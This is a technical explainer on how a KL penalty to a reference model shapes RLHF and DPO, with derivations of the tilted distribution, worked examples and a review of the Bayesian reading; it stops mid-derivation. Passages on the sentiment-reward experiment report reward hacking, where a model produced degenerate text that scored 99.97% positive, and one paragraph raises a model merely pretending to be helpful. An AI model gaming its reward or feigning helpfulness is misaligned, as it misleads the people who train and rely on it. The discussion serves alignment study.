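# How KL anchoring to a reference model changes what alignment training optimizes

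## Background: rewards, reference models and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgments of its responses. The usual version maximizes a score that stands in for those judgments, minus a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, normally the one that training started from. The penalty uses Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions, to measure how far the model has moved. This practice is called KL anchoring or KL regularization.

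### From a pretrained model to a reference model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y\mid x)$. In reinforcement learning, a rule for choosing actions is called a *policy*, so the model is a policy whose action is the entire response.

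Pretraining fits these probabilities to a very large body of text, and the resulting model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, made by training that base model further, answers in two sentences and stops.

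Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the first part of that further training. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of those responses. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. The SFT model then does double duty. One copy goes on to further training, and a frozen copy usually serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. (An earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning can fill the same role, as Lambert notes.)

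### From comparisons to a reward

Writing ideal responses is slow, and scoring responses on an absolute scale is unreliable. In early trials for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, so they asked labelers to pick the best of four continuations instead. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses to a prompt and used every pair in the ranking, which gives 6 comparisons for four responses and 36 for nine. These labels are still noisy, as Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

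To turn such comparisons into a number, practitioners lean on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise contests from 1952. It gives each response a reward $r(x,y)$ and assumes that the chance of preferring $A$ to $B$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

If the rewards are equal, $A$ wins half the time. If $A$'s reward is higher by 1, it wins about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

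Two raters can value the responses identically and still differ in how consistently they choose the one they value more. If $u$ is a rater's utility and $s$ is how sharply the rater's choices follow it, the probability of preferring response $A$ to response $B$ is a logistic function of $s\,(u(A)-u(B))$. Comparisons determine only the product of $s$ and $u$, so the scale of a reward fitted to them depends partly on the rater's consistency.

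The *reward model* is a neural network that estimates $r$. Typically it is a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Fitting it means minimizing, over all the labeled pairs,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred, $y_l$ the one the labeler rejected, and $\sigma$ the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. A pair that the network scores 2 points apart in the right order contributes a loss of 0.13. The same gap in the wrong order contributes 2.13. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it compactly: this is logistic regression on reward differences. Adding a constant to every reward for a given prompt therefore changes nothing, and zero is wherever one cares to put it. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

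### KL divergence

For a single prompt, which the notation here leaves out, the KL divergence of a policy from the reference model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The KL divergence measures how much more probable responses sampled from the policy are under the policy than under the reference model. It is the average logarithm of that probability ratio, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

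Suppose that a prompt admits only two responses, $A$ and $B$, and that the reference model gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Training moves the policy to 0.5 and 0.5. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx -0.29+0.80=0.51 \text{ nats}$$

Swapping the two distributions, so that the average runs over the reference model's samples, gives 0.37 instead. People call KL divergence a distance, but a distance would come out the same both ways. At the extremes the two directions have almost nothing in common:

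| Policy's probabilities for A and B | KL(π‖π_ref), the usual penalty | KL(π_ref‖π), the other direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.11 | infinite |
| 0 and 1 | 2.30 | infinite |

Under the usual penalty, dropping the rare response $B$ altogether gives a KL divergence of 0.11 nats, while moving all probability onto $B$ gives about twenty times as much. As Lambert explains, the penalty is large when the policy puts substantial probability where the reference model puts little. A policy that always gave a response to which the reference model assigns one chance in a million would have a divergence of 13.8 nats, which is large but finite. The divergence becomes infinite only if the policy gives some probability to a response whose reference probability is exactly zero. The KL direction used in RLHF therefore penalizes a policy much more for taking up responses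 the reference model seldom gives than for abandoning them.

### The plain objective and the anchored objective

With a reward and a divergence in hand, there are two things one might ask training to maximize:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{plain:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\\[4pt] \text{anchored:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]\end{aligned}$$

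The weight $\beta$ is the amount of expected reward needed to offset one more nat of divergence. Implementations subtract the penalty from the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common setup, which adds the reward model's score once, at the end of the response, and subtracts each token's share of the penalty at that token.

The plain objective is easy to solve in theory. Expected reward is a weighted average of the responses' rewards, so it can't exceed the highest one. Suppose three responses have rewards of 3, 3 and 2.9. A policy that gives each a third of the probability has an expected reward of about 2.97. Moving the last response's share to the other two raises this to 3, the maximum. A response with even slightly less than the highest reward therefore gets zero probability at the maximum. Splitting the probability between the two tied responses evenly, splitting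 it 99 to 1, or putting it all on one gives the same expected reward.

Nothing in this argument mentions the reference model. If the SFT model gave the 2.9 response nine chances in ten, the plain optimum would still give it none. Nor does variety earn anything. A policy that maximizes expected reward may happen to be diverse when several responses tie for first place, but the objective contains no reason for it to be. (In a real run the starting point does leave traces, because training takes small steps and stops early. That is a fact about the optimizer. The objective has no say in it.)

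Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome distribution collapse. They argue that it is separate from the familiar problems with reinforcement learning, because neither perfect exploration nor a reward that captured human preferences exactly would prevent it. To the objection that a translation or a summary needs only the single best output, they reply that a full distribution carries usable information about the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor. The first point seems right. The second is weaker than it looks, because maximizing the plain objective selects the highest-reward response, which need not be the most probable one.

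With the KL penalty, the optimal policy depends on the size of the gaps between rewards as well as on how they rank responses. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. This is correct for finding the top response. But the anchored objective trades reward against KL divergence, measured in nats, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, even though the rankings stay the same.

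The size of the gaps between reward scores comes from the Bradley-Terry fit, which puts reward in units of log-odds of human preference. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) tested this and found that score gaps predicted preference rates very well for a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. The paper acknowledges that there is "no good reason" to use this score directly as the reward, but does so for simplicity, following earlier work. It suggests that a reward that punished bad responses more heavily might be better.

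### Why practitioners added the penalty

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) says that the KL penalty helps to stabilize results, preserve fluency and mitigate reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting its flaws. These are now the standard reasons for using the penalty, and their history starts with work on music.

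Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, took the penalty from KL-control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward while staying close to some prior behavior. They trained a small network on melodies from 30,000 songs, then rewarded it for following composition rules from a textbook. They knew the rules were incomplete and did not fully trust the data, so they used the penalty to combine the two. In the original network's melodies, 63% of notes fell in overlong repeated stretches. After training on the rules with the original network as a prior, that share fell to nearly zero, and listeners preferred the new melodies. A comparison model trained on the rules alone drifted so far that its choices were about as probable under the original network as random picks from the 38 available options.

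*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) raised the same concern about dialogue. Its chatbots were rewarded for signs that users were enjoying themselves and for asking questions. The version trained on reward alone asked a question every turn and filled every reply to the maximum length, with lines such as "where did you say to me?". People rated its fluency 2.4 on a seven-point scale, against 3.2 for the same method with a KL penalty. The argument from stability also comes from this paper. The chatbots learned from a fixed batch of old conversations, and a model trained this way tends to overestimate the value of replies it has hardly any data on. A penalty for leaving the pretrained model keeps it away from those replies. Users reacted more warmly to the anchored chatbots than to the pretrained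 model, but did not rate their quality any higher.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to GPT-2 and also tested what happened without it. They rewarded the model for continuing passages of fiction in a way that a sentiment classifier, trained on product reviews, would mark as positive. Without the penalty, the model produced strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier scored as 99.97% positive on average. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness produced different gibberish with the same score. The penalty therefore kept the text coherent by holding the model close to a model of ordinary English, not just by keeping its outputs varied.

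Later researchers kept the KL penalty but mostly gave fewer reasons for it. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. For InstructGPT (2022), Ouyang and colleagues mentioned only over-optimization of the reward model. Anthropic's researchers used the penalty the same year with $\beta = 0.001$. The divergence in their runs was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 units of reward. A difference of 0.1 shifts a Bradley-Terry preference only from 50% to about 52.5%, and the researchers wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Even so, Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use one as of 2026.

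Most of these reasons treat the penalty as a precaution, needed only because the reward model and the optimizer aren't good enough to maximize reward directly. Ziegler and colleagues also gave a different kind of reason. Because their labelers judged only style, the researchers relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and relevant, and they counted the penalty as part of the definition of those tasks. Even a perfect model of the labelers' judgments would not have made it redundant. This raises the question of whether the penalty is only a safeguard in the pursuit of maximum reward or changes the goal itself.

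## The solution of the anchored objective

We can write down the exact solution of the anchored objective without training a model. We can therefore check whether the penalty would change the solution even with a perfect reward and a perfect optimizer.

### The tilted distribution

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

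where the probabilities have to sum to one. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, handles that condition with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a price on probability. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)-\lambda=0$$

Since $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are the same for every response, $r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ must also be the same for every response at the optimum. If it were higher for one response than for another, shifting a little probability toward the first would raise the objective. Solving for the log-ratio and exponentiating gives

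$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda+\beta}{\beta}\right)$$

The last factor doesn't depend on $y$, so all it does is make the probabilities sum to one. Writing it as $1/Z$ gives the solution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

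This is the *tilted distribution*, which some papers call a Gibbs distribution. It multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. The solution is unique because, as Fan notes, the objective is strictly concave in the probabilities. The derivation needs a positive $\beta$ and a finite $Z$, and $Z$ is finite whenever the reward has an upper limit.

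Under this formula, every response with nonzero reference probability keeps nonzero probability, even though dropping a rare response would add little KL divergence. As $\pi(y)$ approaches zero, the term $-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ grows without bound, so restoring a small enough amount of probability to a dropped response always raises the objective.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 1, 2 and 3. At $\beta=1$ the unscaled weights are $0.90e\approx2.45$, $0.09e^2\approx0.67$ and $0.01e^3\approx0.20$. Dividing each weight by their sum, 3.31, gives the probabilities in the third row below.

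| β | A (reward 1) | B (reward 2) | C (reward 3) | Expected reward | KL(π*‖π_ref), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| → ∞ | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 1.11 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.890 | 0.098 | 0.012 | 1.12 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 1.32 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 1.83 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.939 | 2.94 | 4.22 |
| → 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.61 |

Without the KL penalty, the optimal policy always gives C. With the penalty at $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives the worst of the three responses almost three quarters of the time, even though the reward is exact and the optimization is perfect. The penalty therefore changes the goal, and at this $\beta$ the change is large.

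### The log-odds rule

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another cancels $Z$. Taking logarithms leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

The log-odds of two responses equal their reference log-odds plus the reward difference over $\beta$. No other response enters into it.

A response with lower reward therefore stays more probable than one with higher reward whenever its reference log-odds advantage is larger than the reward difference divided by $\beta$. The reference model makes A 90 times as probable as C, a log-odds advantage of 4.5, and C's reward is higher by 2. A and C are equally probable when $2/\beta=4.5$, or $\beta\approx0.444$. A is the most probable response at higher $\beta$ and C at lower $\beta$. B is never the most probable, because as $\beta$ falls, C passes B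 at about 0.455, before either overtakes A. At $\beta\approx0.444$, A, B and C have probabilities 0.339, 0.322 and 0.339, so a small change in $\beta$ around this point changes the most probable response without changing the distribution much.

The rule also helps interpret the size of $\beta$. One extra point of reward makes up for a response being 2.7 times less probable under the reference model at $\beta=1$, and about 22,000 times less probable at $\beta=0.1$. The most probable response under $\pi^*$ is the one with the highest $r(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, which is why some people interpret the reference model as having values of its own.

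When the reward comes from a Bradley-Terry fit, $e^{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}$ is the odds that a rater prefers the first response to the second. So at $\beta=1$, the policy's odds of producing the first response rather than the second are the reference model's odds times the raters' odds. At $\beta=0.5$ the raters' odds are squared, and at $\beta=0.1$ they are raised to the tenth power.

### Extreme cases

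As $\beta$ grows, $\exp(r/\beta)$ approaches 1 for every response and the tilted distribution approaches the reference model. With a penalty that strong, finding the anchored optimum is a different task from finding the highest-reward response. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), a study of agents that learn rewards by trial and error, notes that an algorithm can come very close to the best possible anchored score over time and still earn less unpenalized reward than it could.

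As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the log-odds of any lower-reward response against a top one go to minus infinity. Two responses tied for the top keep their reference odds at every $\beta$, because their reward difference is zero. The optimal policy therefore approaches the reference model restricted to the highest-reward responses. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves this for rewards of 0 and 1 and points out that the limit differs from setting $\beta$ to zero, which doesn't determine how to divide probability among tied responses. With any positive penalty, exactly one policy is optimal.

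A response with a reference probability of exactly zero has none under $\pi^*$ either, however high its reward, because giving it any would make the penalty infinite. The softmax that turns a language model's outputs into probabilities never produces an exact zero, so in practice the relevant quantity is how expensive a very improbable response is. If the reference model gives a response probability $p$, a policy that always gives that response has

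$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\log\frac{1}{p},\qquad J(\pi)=r(y)-\beta\log\frac{1}{p}$$

A policy that always gives C has a KL divergence of $\log 100\approx4.6$ nats from the reference model. At $\beta=1$ this policy scores $3-4.6=-1.6$, while the unchanged reference model scores 1.11. It scores higher than the reference model only when $\beta$ is below about 0.41.

The numbers are far larger for real text. If each token of a 200-token response has a reference probability of one half, a policy that always produces that exact wording has a KL divergence of 139 nats from the reference model, which subtracts about 14 points of reward at $\beta=0.1$. Always producing a certain *kind* of response requires much less divergence. If the reference model produces a correct proof, in any wording, 1% of the time, a policy that always produces a correct proof has a divergence of 4.6 nats,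 provided it keeps the relative probabilities of the wordings the same.

### Training as distribution matching

The definition of $\pi^*$ can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the solution:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

(Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, starts from this same line.) Putting it into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

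$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The KL term is zero at $\pi=\pi^*$, so the best attainable score is $\beta\log Z$, and

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) states that a policy's score falls short of the maximum by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the tilted distribution $\pi^*$, provided the policy gives no probability to responses the reference model rules out. The penalty instead uses the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. In the example at $\beta=1$, the maximum score is 1.198. The untrained reference model scores 1.11, and its shortfall of 0.088 is its KL divergence from $\pi^*$. The policy that always gives C falls short by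 2.80, which is $\log(1/0.061)$.

Maximizing the anchored objective is therefore equivalent to matching a particular distribution, $\pi^*$. Dymetman stresses that this holds even when the network cannot represent $\pi^*$, because the policy with the highest score in any set also has the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Nobody can compute $Z$ for a real language model, since the sum runs over every possible response, but $Z$ is the same for every policy. Reward minus penalty therefore ranks policies by their closeness to $\pi^*$ even when $\pi^*$ is unknown. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* gives this as its reason for using reward minus penalty to compare training methods.

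The factor $\beta$ multiplies the KL divergence from the tilted distribution, so when $\beta$ is small, the target is still well defined but the objective barely penalizes a policy for missing it. At $\beta=0.001$, the value Anthropic's researchers used in 2022, a policy 10 nats away from the tilted distribution scores only 0.01 reward points below the optimum, a gap that noise in a reward estimate could easily hide.

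Language models choose tokens one at a time, while the tilt applies to complete responses. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives the step-by-step version of the identity, in which the shortfall is $\beta$ times the expected sum of the KL divergences at each step, over responses sampled from the policy. The optimal choice at each step depends on what can follow. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) computes this choice for a simple reference model, whose next token depends only on the previous one, using a recursion that runs backward from the final token. In the three-response example, suppose B and C open with the same word and A opens with another. The reference model uses the shared word 10% of the time. At $\beta=0.5$ the tilted distribution uses it 57% of the time because it leads to good responses, although the word earns no reward by itself.

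### A limit in place of a penalty

One could also cap the KL divergence instead of penalizing it, and maximize expected reward subject to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\Delta$. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, show that the solution is again a tilted distribution, with $\beta$ set so that the divergence equals $\Delta$.

The tilted distribution has the highest expected reward of any policy that is no further from the reference model in KL divergence. In the example, the solution for $\beta=0.5$ lies 0.92 nats from the reference model. If another policy within 0.92 nats had a higher expected reward, its penalty would be no larger, so it would beat the tilted distribution on the anchored objective, which is impossible because the tilted distribution maximizes that objective. Yang and colleagues also draw the argument for three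 outcomes, as a triangle whose points are all the possible distributions. Policies with equal expected reward lie on straight lines, and policies with equal KL divergence lie on closed curves around the reference model. The best policy under a given KL limit is the point where the limit's curve touches the line with the highest expected reward. Loosening the limit moves that point along a path, and lowering $\beta$ traces out the same path.

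Once the KL limit exceeds 4.61 nats in the example, a policy can give C every time, so raising the limit further has no effect and the matching penalty is zero. The penalty that matches a given limit also depends on the prompt. For a prompt with the same three rewards but equal reference probabilities, $\beta=0.5$ leads to a divergence of 0.66 nats instead of 0.92. *What Is Lost in Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point about a related problem, in which the KL limit is measured to a different target distribution, and adds that the matching penalty also changes with the reward and the base model. Using one $\beta$ for all prompts therefore corresponds to limiting the average divergence, and capping each prompt separately would require a separate $\beta$ for each.

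Yang and colleagues also show that if a policy respects the limit and its expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, it lies within $\varepsilon/\beta$ nats of the tilted distribution. At $\beta=0.5$, a policy whose reward is 0.05 below the best can diverge by at most 0.1 nats, so any method that does nearly as well must produce nearly the same policy. At $\beta=0.001$, the same shortfall allows up to 50 nats, so the guarantee constrains the policy very little.

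### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result. The tilted distribution has the same form, and Korbak and colleagues argue that this explains the purpose of the penalty. In their interpretation, the reference model is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the likelihood, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior.

Their appendix makes the evidence concrete. Let the reward be the logarithm of the probability that a response is inoffensive, so that $\exp(r(y))$ is that probability, and let $O=1$ stand for the event that the response is inoffensive. By Bayes' rule,

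$$p(y\mid O=1)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y))}{p(O=1)}$$

This is the tilted distribution at $\beta=1$, and $Z$ turns out to be the share of the reference model's responses that are inoffensive. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\log p(O=1)=\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[e^{r(y)}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is the anchored objective, which statisticians call the evidence lower bound. Maximizing it to approximate a posterior is called variational inference. By the shortfall identity, the gap between the two sides is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and observes that it is mathematically the same as the basic justification for variational inference.

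Korbak and colleagues' best argument that this reading adds something to the algebra is that it separates choosing a target distribution from sampling from it, which reinforcement learning combines. Training is only one way to sample from the target. Another is to draw responses from the reference model and accept each with probability $\exp((r(y)-r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward. The accepted responses follow $\pi^*$ exactly. In the example, this takes about 6 draws per accepted response at $\beta=1$ and about 94 at $\beta=0.2$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* uses sampling instead of training for agents whose weights are inaccessible. Because choosing the target and sampling from it are separate steps, a bad result can come from a badly chosen target or from a poor approximation to a good one, and each problem needs a different fix.

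Korbak and colleagues also argue that distribution matching accounts for the success of anchored training. They cite what they call a double dissociation, in which reward maximization without distribution matching makes language models degenerate, while some distribution-matching methods that aren't reinforcement learning work well. This evidence suggests that staying near a sensible distribution matters, but it doesn't show that the posterior under this particular prior is the right target. In the experiments with flawed rewards, it is also hard to tell whether poor results come from the objective or the reward.

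*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives this reading more weight because its plan for safe AI depends on it. If further training only conditions a pretrained model on some observation, the result still predicts text, and people can reason about what it predicts. That reasoning fails if training turns the model into an agent pursuing reward. The paper treats the KL penalty as a way to get conditioning rather than such an agent. Without the penalty, it says, the update is infinite, as though the observation were "absolute truth". The paper also cautions that real runs may not converge to the posterior, and that even if they do, a reward for helpfulness could correspond to conditioning on a helpful AI or on an AI pretending to be helpful.

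### Is the penalty only an aid to optimization?

Korbak and colleagues also published the argument as an online post, and several replies rejected its premise. The critics wrote that if one response is best, a model should give that response, just as a program that finds the shortest path through a maze shouldn't spread its answers over the ten shortest. Anyone who wants ten different attempts at a problem can ask for that in the reward, for instance by rewarding an answer for being right given that the earlier ones were wrong. The critics considered closeness to web text a strange proxy for that kind of variety. In their view, the penalty is useful because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its movement enough for the reward model to keep up.

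Korbak replied that web text may already be roughly in line with human preferences, in which case a reward model only has to be right about text that resembles it. He added that someone with a prior shouldn't trust a reward model blindly anyway. But he conceded that staying close to the original distribution may have only instrumental value if the goal is a decision-maker and training on text was just a step toward building it. Closeness may be valuable in itself if the goal is a store of knowledge and common sense.

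The critics are right that the mathematics cannot settle this, because the tilted distribution solves the anchored objective whether or not anyone should want that objective. But their remedy is harder to carry out than it sounds. A reward that scores each response separately can never make a varied policy do better than one that always gives the best response. Diversity has to come from a reward that scores several responses together, as in the critics' example, or from a term that depends on the policy's probabilities, as the KL penalty does.

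The two views also differ on what to do as reward models improve. If the penalty is an aid to optimization, $\beta$ should fall toward zero, until the reference model only breaks ties between responses with equal reward. On the Bayesian view, better evidence produces larger reward differences, which outweigh the prior except where they remain small and the reference model still determines which responses are preferred.

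### What makes exp(reward/β) evidence?

The Bayesian reading is exact in Korbak and colleagues' appendix because the reward is a log-probability and $\beta$ is 1. They remark that any other $\beta$ "can be absorbed into r". That is algebraically true, but whether the reading is exact then depends on the scale of the reward. Suppose a classifier gives a polite reply a 99% chance of being inoffensive and an insult 1%, and the reference model produces the two equally often. At $\beta=1$ the posterior probability of the polite reply is 0.99. At $\beta=0.5$ it is 0.9999, which would be the correct posterior if two independent classifiers had reached the same verdict, but here there is only one. In general, lowering $\beta$ counts the same evidence $1/\beta$ times, which is a thousand times at $\beta=0.001$.

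*Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward, so that training can be read as conditioning the reference model on the property. Failing that, it recommends a bounded reward, which limits the size of the update. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, training can multiply the odds between any two responses by at most about 22,000. A yes-or-no reward isn't enough by itself to make training equivalent to conditioning. Rewarding pictures with 1 if they contain a cat and 0 if they don't, at $\beta=1$, multiplies the odds of a cat by 2.7, whereas conditioning on a cat would rule out every picture without one.

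Bradley-Terry rewards fall somewhere in between. Their unit is fixed, but the odds that a rater prefers one response to another are not the likelihood of an observation given each response, and treating them as if they were is a choice. The factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ also ignores uncertainty about the reward. A score of 2 tilts the distribution by the same amount whether it comes from a thousand comparisons or a wild guess. Critics have long raised the neglect of uncertainty as a problem with treating reinforcement learning as inference. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* shows that the popular version of this approach can perform poorly on very basic problems where an agent has to explore to learn what its actions are worth. Fan calls $\exp(r/\beta)$ a "pseudo-likelihood", which seems about right for most preference training.

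Korbak and colleagues admit that their perspective offers little guidance on choosing hyperparameters, including $\beta$, the most important one here. Practitioners usually pick $\beta$ by looking at results. For answers that are simply right or wrong, Dymetman proposes a more transparent method, which is to choose the desired share of correct answers and compute $\beta$ from it. By the log-odds rule, a reference model that is right 10% of the time reaches 90% at $\beta\approx0.23$ and 99% at $\beta\approx0.15$. This is a sensible way to set a parameter, but it reverses the usual order of inference, since it starts from the desired posterior and solves for the strength of the evidence.

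## What DPO computes

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes two compute-intensive parts of RLHF, the separate reward model and the generation of new responses during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler way to optimize the anchored objective. In the paper's tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF on summarization and single-turn dialogue. In theory the two methods have the same optimum, but only under conditions that real preference data rarely meets.

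### From the tilted distribution to a loss

The derivation starts from the tilted distribution in its rearranged form, in which a response's reward is $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus $\beta\log Z$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $\beta\log Z$ is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels:

$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}\right)$$

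The cancellation makes the method practical, since $Z$ was the only term out of reach. Anyone with the weights can compute the probability of a given response. DPO puts the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$ and minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)\big)\big],\qquad \hat r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

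This is the ordinary reward-model loss with the reward replaced by $\hat r$, which Rafailov and colleagues call the *implicit reward*. In the three-response example from the previous section, where A, B and C have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the tilted distribution at $\beta=1$ has implicit rewards of −0.20, 0.80 and 1.80. Each is lower than the true reward by $\log Z$, which is 1.20 here. This shift changes neither the raters' predicted choices nor the optimal policy, because it is the same for every response to a given prompt.

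Each labeled pair pushes the preferred response's probability up and the rejected one's down. The strength of the push is proportional to $\sigma(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w))$, so pairs the policy currently gets wrong get more weight. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has weight one half. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

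The DPO loss has no term that measures KL divergence. In the anchored objective, $\beta$ weights the KL penalty, while in the DPO loss it only converts log-ratios into log-odds. If raters prefer a response 75% of the time, DPO fits that by multiplying the response's odds over the rejected one by 3 at $\beta=1$ and by about 59,000 at $\beta=0.1$. Those are the right factors for reaching $\pi^*$, but the anchoring now depends entirely on whether the data determine how far each ratio should move.

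### When the minimum is the tilted distribution

Suppose that raters prefer A to B with probability $p$, and let $h$ be the difference between the two implicit rewards. Averaged over many labels, the loss on this pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(h)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-h)$$

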